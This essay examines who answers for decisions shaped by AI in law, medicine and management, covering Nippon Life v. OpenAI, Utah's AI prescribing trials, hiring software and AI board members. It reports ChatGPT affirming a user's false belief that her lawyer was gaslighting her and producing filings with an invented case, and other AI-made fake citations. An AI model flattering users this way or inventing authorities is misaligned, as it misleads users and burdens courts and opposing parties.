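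Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer in January 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her she couldn't because she had signed away any further claims. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT's answer was yes. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, which the court rejected. She then filed dozens of other documents, some in a second lawsuit, and one cited a case that doesn't exist.

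The insurer makes three claims:

- OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement.
- OpenAI helped her to abuse the legal process.
- OpenAI practised law without a licence.

It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order to stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is "not a 'person,' but a tool" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney*, 2026) and that the insurer should direct its complaint at people who misuse ChatGPT. By October 2026, both sides had set out their arguments, but the case was still pending (Kalish, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, 2026).

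Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for saying that ChatGPT improves access to justice but also that it only predicts words and can't know or intend anything. These claims are compatible, since a book of legal forms can help people without knowing anything. But ChatGPT, unlike a book of forms, can read a lawyer's letter and tell the client that the lawyer is manipulating her.

The insurer replies that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT. This avoids the question of whether a machine can practise law, much as the tribunal in *Moffatt* avoided asking whether a chatbot could be responsible. The reply helps less with the claim about the settlement, which requires that OpenAI knew about the contract and intended Dela Torre to break it. The insurer says OpenAI knew because she had told ChatGPT and because the company monitors conversations. But if telling a chatbot something always counted as telling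 the company, OpenAI would count as knowing the private business of hundreds of millions of people.

Kalish also notes that a 1917 Illinois law bans corporations from providing legal services. That law seems to fit the case better than the one the insurer relied on, an older law written for unlicensed individuals.

Under the insurer's licensing claim, ChatGPT would have given unlicensed legal advice even if it had correctly told Dela Torre that her lawyer was right and the case was over. That advice would have left her better off and given the insurer no reason to complain, so it is difficult to see whom a ban on it would protect.

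Dela Torre's lawyer correctly told her what she didn't want to hear, and she replaced him with ChatGPT, whose answers supported her position. She then seems to have had no one prepared to disappoint her. The insurer alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged. If so, OpenAI had the sort of conflict of interest that a duty of loyalty is supposed to prevent. But that duty would protect Dela Torre, who isn't the one suing.

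### An unaccountable answer or none

A lawyer's duties to clients don't help people who can't afford a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. A tenant who has ten days to respond to an eviction notice may have to choose between asking a chatbot and guessing. Even if only a lawyer can really advise her, because only a lawyer can be disciplined, telling her so doesn't help her respond.

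People in her position are already using AI. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people representing themselves, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT appeared. Limiting legal work to licensed professionals is also not inevitable. A New Hampshire law of 1842 let any citizen over 21 practise law, and Indiana's 1851 constitution gave the same right to every voter. Illinois was stricter, and its Supreme Court explained in 1841 that the restriction protected litigants from the mistakes and ignorance of "pretenders".

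The court cases make AI help look worse than no help. Sharp describes a taxpayer without a lawyer who presented a tribunal with nine invented decisions. The taxpayer said she couldn't see that it made any difference, because there must have been real decisions like them. She hadn't known that real decisions were available free online. In another tax case, the tribunal said that relying on AI could raise people's hopes and waste the court's time.

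But judges mostly notice AI when it goes wrong. A tenant who used a chatbot to write a sound letter to her landlord, and kept her home, won't appear in a judgment about invented citations. The best-known cases also don't show what happens to people who have no alternative, because Heppner, Dela Torre and the businessman with the £89.4 million claim all had lawyers. Better evidence would come from comparing how cases end for similar people without lawyers, some with access to AI and some without.

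The comparison would also have to include opposing parties. Nippon Life says it spent about $300,000 responding to Dela Torre, who could not have produced so many filings without ChatGPT. A lawyer's duty to bring only arguable claims protects opponents and courts from that kind of expense. Someone choosing between a chatbot and no help has little reason to consider that expense.

Some services try to make legal help cheaper while keeping the duties lawyers owe. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts through the English courts. The client has to approve each step, the system doesn't suggest case law, and named solicitors are accountable for what it produces. This seems sensible for standard claims with a lot of paperwork and little room for judgement. But it serves businesses that are owed money, and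 the people they claim from may be the ones who can't afford a lawyer.

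## Medicine: who answers when AI recommends or prescribes

A doctor who follows an AI system's recommendation usually has to answer for it, much like a lawyer who files a chatbot's research. Tanner (2026) reports in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* that in most American states the health care provider remains liable if the patient is harmed. But in 2026 Utah began trials in which AI systems renew prescriptions and even write new ones, and doctors check fewer of them as each trial goes on. A patient harmed by one of these prescriptions might be able to claim on a company's insurance and read a doctor's later review, but might find that no clinician decided to prescribe the drug.

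### When software counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that recommends treatments. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four criteria:

1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
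2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's history or clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about a particular patient.

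The fourth criterion requires software to leave room for the clinician's own judgement. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, recommends that developers meet it by explaining in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, which patients' data it draws on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out anything missing from the patient's record. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the criterion, because the clinician probably wouldn't have time to review this information. The FDA is also concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems.

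The knee calculator would probably be exempt if it explained its 4% well enough. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software estimates the risk of death and complications after a lung transplant, to help doctors and patients plan. But if the calculator also analysed the patient's X-ray, it would fail the first criterion and count as a device.

A screen that displayed only "surgery recommended" would be a harder case, because the FDA thinks software that gives one specific instruction, instead of a set of options, fails the third criterion. But under the 2026 guidance, it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software could recommend that a patient with chronic back pain see a spine surgeon, as long as a clinician reviewed the recommendation.

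Critics had complained that the FDA's 2022 guidance imposed conditions that weren't in the statute, according to the law firm Covington (2026). In *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte described the first version of the new guidance, from early January, as a move towards a more hands-off approach.

Software that makes recommendations directly to patients still meets the definition of a device, so the same program could be exempt on a surgeon's screen and a device on a patient's phone. In effect, the law lets a clinician's check replace some of the regulator's. This makes sense if clinicians do check, but the fourth criterion concerns only what the software is meant to let them do, and a surgeon with forty patients to see may never open the explanation.

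### Why a surgeon might need the system's reasons

Some philosophers argue that a professional who can't see the reasons for a system's recommendation may not be morally responsible for following it. They start from the principle that people are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. For example, someone who flips a light switch and electrocutes a neighbour through an unforeseeable fault isn't to blame for the electrocution, because she knew only that she was turning on a light.

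Suppose an AI system advises against offering the knee patient surgery, because it learned from records in which poorer patients had fewer operations. If the surgeon follows the advice without realizing this, she knows she is advising him to wait, but not that she is passing on a bias against poor patients. She isn't to blame for the bias unless she should have suspected it.

A further problem arises when the surgeon and the system disagree. Suppose she leans towards operating, for good but inconclusive reasons, and the system recommends waiting. It may have found a pattern she missed, or it may be wrong. On this argument, if she can't tell which, her choice between its recommendation and her own judgement is arbitrary. If the system had also recommended surgery, it would not have changed her recommendation. An unexplained recommendation is therefore either pointless or a threat to her responsibility.

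If the system explained why it didn't recommend surgery, the doctor might find that it lists the patient as a smoker, although he quit years ago. Or it might have the right facts but give his diabetes more weight than she does, and she could then reconsider that. It would help her less to learn only that the system would have recommended surgery if he weren't diabetic, because she wouldn't know whether it counted diabetes as a reason against surgery or only as cancelling a reason in favour, such as an expected quick recovery.

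The argument seems right about the bias, but she can do more without reasons than it suggests. Agreement from a system whose errors are independent of hers should make her more confident. And if she knew the system had been right in 80 of its last 100 disagreements with surgeons about similar patients, following it wouldn't be arbitrary, though she would have little to say when the patient asked why he should wait. So she may need the system's reasons more to answer for her recommendation than to make a good one. Those reasons also have to be the ones that produced the system's recommendation, and its explanation may not provide them.

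### The clinician's bind

In *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023) argue that doctors currently bear too much of the responsibility for AI systems' mistakes. They cite an IBM consultant who said that Watson for Oncology made recommendations but didn't decide what a doctor should do, which leaves the doctor to answer for a recommendation that harms a patient.

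They call the doctor a "moral crumple zone", a term they take from M. C. Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs blame that should partly fall on others, in this case the company that developed the system.

An AI system's bad advice is hard for a doctor to spot, even if she is in charge and expected to catch it, because hospitals buy these systems to process more information than she can. If she overrides a recommendation that looks wrong, she may be ignoring something that only the system detected. Smith and colleagues think this is also true of systems that only give probabilities. For example, a surgeon can't easily tell whether an estimate of 4% for a patient should have been 9%.

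They doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, because a full explanation of a complex system may be more than any doctor can take in. A doctor's employer usually pays the damages, but a lawsuit can still hurt her career and wellbeing. They conclude that developers should share the moral responsibility.

They also say the present arrangement gives developers no incentive to make a system safer than profit requires. This may be too pessimistic, since hospitals can stop buying a bad system, and its developer may sometimes owe patients a duty of care. But hospitals will only stop buying it if they find out it is bad, and they may not find out if everyone records its errors as doctors' errors.

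Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors facing claims, raised a similar worry in a 2026 paper calling for changes to the law. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) quotes its description of the problem. A doctor could face a negligence claim for rejecting a recommendation that turns out to have been appropriate. If she follows a bad one, she risks becoming the "liability sink", the obvious target for a claim, even though she has little control over the system. A moral crumple zone takes the blame rather than the legal claims, so a doctor whose employer pays every claim could still be one. Medical Protection also criticises British product liability law for its gap on standalone software.

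The bind is a little looser than it sounds, because negligence depends on whether the doctor took reasonable care, not on whether the recommendation turned out to be right. A surgeon who overrides the system because the patient gave up smoking, and records that reason, has a good defence. But nobody yet knows how much checking a reasonable doctor does. Phillips points out that there is no body of case law on medical AI, but that courts take account of guidance from professional organisations. These organisations could therefore help doctors by saying what to check before accepting a recommendation.

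The two risks may also be unequal. If jurors treated doctors the way participants in Leib and colleagues' experiment treated people who chose selfishly, a doctor would risk more by overriding good advice than by following bad advice, which would give her a reason to defer to the system even when she doubted it. But jurors may expect more independence from a doctor than from someone deciding whether to keep £4.

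The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, wants accountability to fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm. In the knee case, this could be:

- the developer, if the system had learned a bias from old records
- the hospital, if it had connected the system to out-of-date notes
- the surgeon, if the patient had told her about a new chest pain and she had ignored it.

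This division of responsibility is sensible, and it gives each party a reason to fix the faults it can. But the patient may not know which fault caused his injury. It would be easier for him if the hospital had to compensate him first and then recover its costs from the other parties. Doctors' organisations benefit from moving responsibility elsewhere, though that doesn't make them wrong.

Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, said at a Newsweek event that health systems and leading AI labs were in a "standoff" over who would control AI agents and be responsible for them.

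### Doctronic's renewals

In Utah, the company Doctronic offers to take on much of this responsibility. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can temporarily waive rules so that companies can test AI. Under a one-year agreement announced in January 2026, Doctronic's AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines, including antidepressants and blood thinners. It can't start or change a treatment or renew controlled drugs.

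The patient proves who he is and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The AI checks a prescription database and asks about side effects, new illnesses, allergies and other medicines. If everything fits the guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise, a doctor takes over. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) divides the trial into three stages. For the first 250 patients, a Utah doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The company has described the first stage as covering 250 renewals in each class of medicine, which would keep doctors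 reviewing renewals in advance for longer.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They wrote that every refill needs clinical judgement, because a patient may need a different dose or have developed a side effect. They also complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and they asked the state to suspend it immediately.

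The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials explained that the trial already met the standard of care because a doctor was still approving every renewal. This is a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it doesn't show that the later stages will be safe. The officials did say that Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety before moving on.

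Both sides compare the AI with a doctor who reassesses the patient at each refill. According to Doctronic's proposal to the state, doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or ask only a standard set of questions. The company has an interest in saying this, but if it is true, an AI that asks every patient about side effects may be more careful than the practice it replaces, even if it falls short of the care the board wants from doctors.

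Early results are encouraging but limited. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, and the office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they didn't approve a renewal, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate.

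Suppose the AI recommends 1,000 renewals in a month, and two doctors would both decline to approve 30 of them (3%). If the last stage of review is a random 10% sample, it would include about three of those doubtful renewals. Sampling could eventually reveal that the AI was getting worse, but about 27 patients would get their medicine without a doctor looking at the decision. Most of them would probably be fine, since a doctor can want more information about a renewal that turns out to be harmless. But a doubtful renewal of a blood thinner is more worrying than one of a vitamin supplement, so it would make sense to sample the riskier drugs more heavily.

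### Who pays and whose licence is at risk?

Utah's licensing division has agreed not to discipline a clinician who is named as the prescriber of a Doctronic prescription renewal but played no other part in it, provided she has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This is fair to her, because the state could otherwise blame her for a decision she didn't make. But a doctor's name on a prescription normally means that the doctor has vouched for it, and in the later stages of the trial the name might be there only because the form requires one.

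Doctronic is less likely to mislead patients and pharmacists because it has to tell patients that they are dealing with AI and tell pharmacists which renewals came from it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids AI products to use words implying that a licensed human is providing the care, but a real doctor's name on a prescription she never saw can give much the same impression.

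Under the agreement, injured patients can still pursue any legal remedy they have against Doctronic. Fortune (2026) reports that the company has a malpractice policy covering the AI. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK, "we will take the risk", and predicted that the system would be much safer than a human doctor.

But insurance pays only if the patient has a valid claim. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for problems with it. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford University, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it isn't clear whether the company behind an AI will have the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has yet asked the courts. A company could make this much clearer by promising in its terms to accept a prescribing doctor's liability.

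An insurer can also do some of a regulator's work. If it expects to pay for bad renewals, it has a reason to ask how often the AI makes them and to charge more if the rate is worrying. It has much less reason to care about errors that annoy patients without giving them a claim, or to tell patients why an error happened.

Patients would depend mainly on records for explanations. Doctronic has to log every decision point in its system, so a patient who had a bleed could find out whether the AI had asked about his other medicines and what he had replied. The log might be more accurate than a busy doctor's memory. Because Doctronic only renews prescriptions, the clinician who first chose the drug can still explain why the patient takes it.

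### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health's trial removes that clinician too. Since 5 October 2026, its app has been able to issue new prescriptions to adults in Utah with mild to moderate acne. Patients photograph their faces and fill in their medical histories. The AI scores the acne, chooses from eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that the trial excludes some patients, including those who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems, and that Nolla must report any harmful reaction to the state within 24 hours.

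The review stages resemble Doctronic's but are shorter. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the first 100 patients get their prescriptions only once a doctor has approved them. The AI then prescribes for another 400 without waiting for approval, and a doctor looks over those prescriptions every week. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. Every prescription carries a clinician's name, although the AI writes it.

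The table sets out what this probably means for a patient with a complaint. The entries about payment are partly predictions, because the courts haven't settled who is liable.

| Stage | Who can explain the prescription | Who pays for harm | Who can lose a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each one first (Doctronic's first 250 patients, Nolla's first 100) | The doctor, who can give her own reasons for approving it | The doctor, the company or their insurers | The doctor, if she approved it carelessly |
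| A doctor reviews each one afterwards (Doctronic's next 1,000 patients, Nolla's next 400) | The company, from its records; the doctor can say whether she agrees | Most likely the company or its insurer | Perhaps the doctor, if her review was careless |
| A doctor reviews a sample (5–10% a month for Doctronic, at least 10% for Nolla) | Usually only the company, from its records | Most likely the company or its insurer | For Doctronic, usually nobody, but the state can end its waiver |

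The biggest change comes between the first two stages. A doctor who approves a prescription in advance can stop it, so she shares responsibility for it. A doctor who reads it a week later can warn the patient and report a fault, but the patient may already have used the cream for several days, so her review mainly helps later patients.

Even the first stage depends on how carefully she reads. If she approves fifty prescriptions an hour because the AI is nearly always right, she is in nearly the same position as the drone supervisors who had only one permitted action. The trials could test for this by mixing in a few deliberately bad recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch.

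It also matters who picks the reviewer. Nolla met with the licensing board before the state approved its trial, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. She has less reason to please the company than a doctor on its payroll would.

Nolla's app would probably count as a device under the FDA's criteria, because it analyses photographs for a medical purpose and recommends treatment directly to patients. Utah's waiver doesn't change this, since a state can waive its own licensing law but not federal law.

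John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, says that AI systems practising medicine on their own would have to meet the same high standards as humans, and he doesn't think they can. That standard may be too strict for acne cream, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, according to Luis Wenus, who runs the acne treatment app Nolla. The app costs about $5 a month, while a dermatologist's appointment costs $150 to $300. Many patients would reasonably accept a small risk of a rash to save that much money, even with nobody in particular to blame for it. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla's patients can reach a licensed provider by telehealth at any hour, which covers most of what they would need if a cream stung.

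The same reasoning supports Doctronic much less, because a wrong decision about a blood thinner can cause a stroke or a serious bleed. Even if Nolla's trial goes perfectly, regulators might learn little from it about whether a clinician needs to be responsible for prescribing drugs like these.

### Licensing the AI

Some lawmakers want to replace temporary waivers with permanent licences. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank. Its health policy director, Adam Meier, attributes the resistance mainly to the economic fears of doctors and other health workers. They may have those fears, but his explanation doesn't address the Utah board's point that a patient's needs can change between refills.

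Doctors have to pass tests to get a licence, and they can lose it. Regulators could test an AI system on thousands of cases, more thoroughly than any doctor, though they would have to retest it after each significant update. The threat of losing a licence would work only on the company, since current systems have nothing to lose. It could work well if prescribing were the company's main business, but less well if the company were large and prescribing were a small part of what it did.

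Taking away an AI's licence would also be a much bigger step than suspending one doctor. If a doctor loses her licence, her patients can usually find another doctor. If a system that renewed prescriptions for half a million people lost its licence overnight, many of them could run out of medicine before they got an appointment. Regulators might hesitate to act, even though a fault in the system could affect all its patients at once. They would need smaller sanctions, such as bringing back advance review for some patients or taking individual drugs off the system's list. Utah has already removed two drugs from Doctronic's list.

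## Management: who owns a decision shaped by AI recommendations

Regulators can test a system that prescribes acne cream because dermatologists mostly agree about which cream suits which patient. Managers often lack that kind of agreement. Two sensible managers can agree on every fact about the applicants for a job and still hire different people, because one cares more about talent and the other about whether the person will stay. An AI system that recommends an applicant has to weigh these priorities too, so a manager needs to know whose values the recommendation reflects, as well as how well the system's past choices turned out.

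### A weighting nobody chose

Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, argues that the values behind a decision shaped by AI recommendations may belong to nobody who took part in it. The concern is attributability, or whether a judgement expresses a person's own values. In one example, Susan, a recruiter for a large company, wants a diverse workforce, sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first, and likes hard workers but is wary of workaholics. If she reads the applications herself, her choice will reflect all of this. If she accepts an AI recommendation without understanding what drove it, the choice is less her own.

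Zeiser uses the term "attributability gap" for cases where the values a tool presupposes strongly influence a decision, but the person deciding has never endorsed them.

Suppose Susan is hiring an engineer, and her software scores each applicant out of 100 for skill and for how likely they are to stay (retention). All the figures here are invented. The software combines the scores using a weight, w:

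overall score = w × retention + (1 − w) × skill

| | Skill | Retention | Overall score if w = 0.6 | Overall score if w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 90 | 50 | 66 | 78 |
| Ben | 70 | 80 | 76 | 73 |

The software ranks Ben first because it uses a weight of 0.6. Amina would rank first only if the weight were below 0.4. Susan sees just the ranking, and she offers Ben the job.

The 0.6 came from the company's old personnel records. The software's maker trained it to predict which new employees would still be at the company, with good reviews, two years later. Most employees who didn't meet this standard had left, and only a few had bad reviews, so the training gave retention more weight. Someone chose that definition of success, probably because the data were easy to get. But nobody at either company considered how much skill was worth giving up for an employee who would stay longer.

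This differs from having nobody to punish. Susan made the offer and could have refused to, so if she was supposed to read the applications and didn't, her employer can discipline her. The Lamarr Institute's *That wasn’t me!* describes a responsibility gap in hiring, in which a recruitment system that a trusted independent organisation has certified as free of bias still discriminates in rare cases, such as against people of a particular gender and race, although everyone took reasonable care. Susan can be blamed, but blaming her wouldn't make the weighting her judgement. It still wouldn't be her judgement if Ben turned out to be an excellent engineer, because the problem doesn't depend on anything going wrong.

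The two problems are easy to confuse because the word "responsible" is used for both. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a panel finds an executive called Herbert responsible for rejecting an applicant because of her ethnicity. If Herbert had been following a biased ranking, the panel might be right to want him disciplined but wrong to conclude that he was prejudiced.

*The Decision No One Authored* describes the gap differently. On its account, companies can usually trace a decision to someone like Susan, but she can't answer for it because she never judged what should count. If Amina asks why she didn't get the job, Susan can say only that the software preferred Ben. The disagreement is mostly about words, since Zeiser also wants Susan to be able to defend her decision, partly because that would show that the values behind it were hers.

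A sceptic could reply that Susan might not know her own weighting either. Without the software, she might choose Ben because he went to her university, and tell everyone she chose him for his loyalty. That would be a worse reason than the software's, but it would be her own, and her boss could challenge her about it.

People also use other people's values all the time, as Susan does when she follows her company's hiring policy. Zeiser accepts that some of this is unavoidable, treats attributability as a matter of degree, and leaves open which decisions need it. Attributability probably doesn't matter much when hiring someone for a two-week temporary job.

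### Making the judgement one's own

Susan could close the gap by finding out the weighting and deciding whether she agrees with it. Zeiser says she has to know the values built into the software, not just happen to share them. If its maker can't tell her, she could enter made-up applicants and see when the ranking changes. She would find that 10 extra points for retention make up for 15 fewer points for skill. If new engineers take a year to train, she might think that is about right. She would still hire Ben, but the decision would now be her own. She should judge the weighting before she looks at the real ranking, since it is easy to agree with a weighting after seeing whom it favours.

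She could also change the weighting. Retention hardly matters if the job is a six-month project, so she could give it a weight of 0.2, and Amina would then win by 82 to 72. Zeiser prefers software that lets people state or select their values over software that predicts those values from past behaviour. A system that inferred Susan's weighting from her last fifty hires would copy her habits, including any she was trying to drop.

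The software could instead show Susan the two scores and let her weigh them. This helps, but Zeiser points out that descriptions can also contain value judgements. For the retention score, someone had to decide what counts as staying. If the personnel records treat a year's parental leave as leaving, the software may give lower retention scores to women who seem likely to have children. Susan could then weigh the scores carefully and still penalise women for something she thinks shouldn't count.

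### When disagreeing needs a reason

*From Tool to Agent*, based on interviews with 16 American workers, suggests that an AI system can have one of three roles at work. As an assistant, it supports the person who decides, as it did for the doctors in the study. As an arbiter, it makes a decision that a worker then has to explain. As a manager, it directs people's work or makes a recommendation that they are expected to follow.

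The bank employees worked with arbiters, systems that approved or refused loans. One said of her customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. He could only tell the one who was refused that he didn't know why and was sorry. Two branch managers had seen customers go bankrupt because of medical bills or natural disasters, but had little way to make the system take this into account. The researchers call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, because the workers had to answer for decisions the system made.

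A recruiting director, whose position was more like Susan's, could reject the AI's recommendation but said that doing so "feels like the decision that needs defending". If Susan worked on his team, she might understand the weighting, disagree with it and still hire Ben to avoid an argument. Her employer could make this less likely by asking her for a short reason whichever candidate she chose, although she could have a chatbot write it.

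Discouraging disagreement with a system's recommendations is sometimes sensible. A supply chain analyst complained that when people ignored his system's output, "it breaks everything for everyone else." A work schedule is useful only if most people follow it, so it would be a mistake to let each worker choose where to work. Workers may still want a say in how the system makes its assignments. One employee of a multinational chain, for example, wanted to know why the same colleague was always assigned to the bar.

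The study can't separate the effects of these roles from those of the industries, because each role appeared in only one industry. But software could change roles without any change to the program. If a hospital started requiring doctors to justify every departure from its assistant's recommendations, the assistant would become something like a manager.

### What directors can rely on

Company directors often decide on the basis of other people's advice, and the law encourages them to. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, generally don't second-guess an honest and informed business decision. Section 141(e) of the state's corporation law adds that directors are "fully protected" if they rely in good faith on the company's records or on what its officers, employees and committees tell the board. The protection also covers relying on "any other person", provided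 the directors reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise and the company chose the person with reasonable care. Uebler (2010), in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware’s General Corporation Law*, argues that the section should protect even directors with a personal interest in the decision, if their reliance was reasonable.

*AI In The C-Suite* (2026) considers how the section applies to AI. The section's wording fits an AI system badly, because a chatbot isn't a legal person and has no profession. California's law raises the same problem. As National Law Review explains, it covers reports from officers, employees, committees, lawyers, accountants and "other persons".

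Directors might still get protection indirectly. If the finance director checks an AI system's forecast and presents it to the board, the other directors are relying on her. Their claim to have relied on her would be much weaker if they knew she had forwarded it unread. The company could also save the forecast among its records, but it would be strange if that made a chatbot's answer safe to rely on. Directors who fall outside the section lose one defence and have to show in some other way that they took reasonable care, but they aren't automatically liable.

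Lawyers who write about this question mostly recommend supervision. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that directors needn't understand how a machine-learning model works internally but must make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise it. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) adds that they should periodically reassess their reliance on it. These are predictions about how judges will reason. No Delaware court had yet decided a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risks, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis's *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (2026).

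Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that opaque systems undermine the justification for deferring to directors at all. The problem is most serious where there is no agreed right answer. A judge who can't check whether a merger was the correct choice can still check whether the directors thought about it properly. But if the directors adopted a system's recommendation that none of them could explain, it is unclear whose business judgement she would be deferring to.

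Using a chatbot doesn't always make a decision less attributable to the person who used it. The games company Krafton had bought a studio and agreed to pay up to $250 million more if the studio did well. Fortune (2026) reports that Krafton's chief executive feared he had agreed to a bad deal and asked ChatGPT for a "takeover" strategy. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger (2026), in *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, explain that the company then dismissed three of the studio's executives without proper cause and took control of the studio. In March 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that Krafton had broken the contract and reinstated the studio's chief executive. Krafton's chief executive had wanted to avoid the payment before he opened ChatGPT, so the plan clearly served his own aim.

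### AI systems on boards

Some companies have given AI systems a place on the board. In 2024 International Holding Company (IHC), an investment company in Abu Dhabi, introduced Aiden Insight, which it called an "AI advisor", for tasks such as assessing risks and monitoring compliance. The system provides analysis during board meetings. But the Abu Dhabi Media Office describes it as a non-voting observer, so the human directors make the decisions and keep all of a director's duties.

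In September 2025 the government of Kazakhstan, the only shareholder of the sovereign wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna, elected an AI system called SKAI to the fund's board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced it as an independent digital member with voting rights. Marabai (2025) reported in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that it could vote on strategic, financial and governance matters. The fund was later more careful with the word "independent". Its *Board of Directors* page lists SKAI as one of eight members, but not as one of the four independent directors.

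SKAI's seat on the board may conflict with Kazakh law. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025), by the Central Asian law firm Unicase, points out that only a natural person may be a director and that directors may not delegate their work. A person has to give SKAI its documents and sign its ballot when the board votes without meeting, which could count as delegation. This is a practical problem because 16 of the board's 21 meetings in 2025 were absentee votes, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. Unicase suggests that investors ask for a written promise of compensation if a court overturns a decision because of SKAI's involvement.

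SKAI has no legal personality, so it can't owe the fund a duty or be held liable for breaching one. That leaves the seven human directors to answer for the board's decisions. Suppose they split four to three in favour of buying a mine, and SKAI votes against. The vote is tied, and each director can explain only their own vote. SKAI's operators could describe how the system works, but if they defended its vote as their own judgement, they would be acting as unelected directors.

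The vote might also reflect the values of people who left long ago. SKAI analyses board decisions going back to 2008, and none of the human directors at the end of 2025 had joined before July 2020. Zeiser describes a similar system that predicts which treatment other doctors would choose for a breast cancer patient, and doctors can read its predictions as recommendations. The directors might be happy for SKAI to preserve earlier boards' habits, but they should know that they are choosing this.

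It isn't clear how much SKAI's vote matters in practice. It took part in six of the seven meetings held after it joined, but attendance doesn't show whether it ever changed a decision. The fund says its board used AI in 2025 to analyse data and prepare recommendations, and if that is all SKAI does, it is a decision-support tool despite its title of director.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

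Managers also buy advice from consultants, who now use AI themselves. In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review a system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The final report, dated July 2025, cited academic papers that didn't exist and, as Paoli (2025) reports, included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic who studies welfare noticed the errors and contacted a journalist.

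In a letter to Australia's finance department that September, Deloitte (2025) said the employment department had agreed to let it use a tool based on ChatGPT to analyse computer code. Just before it issued the report, the firm explained, its team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete the citations to match a style guide, jobs that must have seemed clerical. The team had been trained to check AI output against its sources, and had corrected some errors but missed others.

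The firm issued corrected documents. Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025), which accompanied the report, says the corrections did not affect its findings. That is plausible if the AI only filled in references for work that people had already done. But a civil servant couldn't have checked a claim in the report, just as the judge couldn't look up the barrister's invented cases. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published another corrected version in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page.

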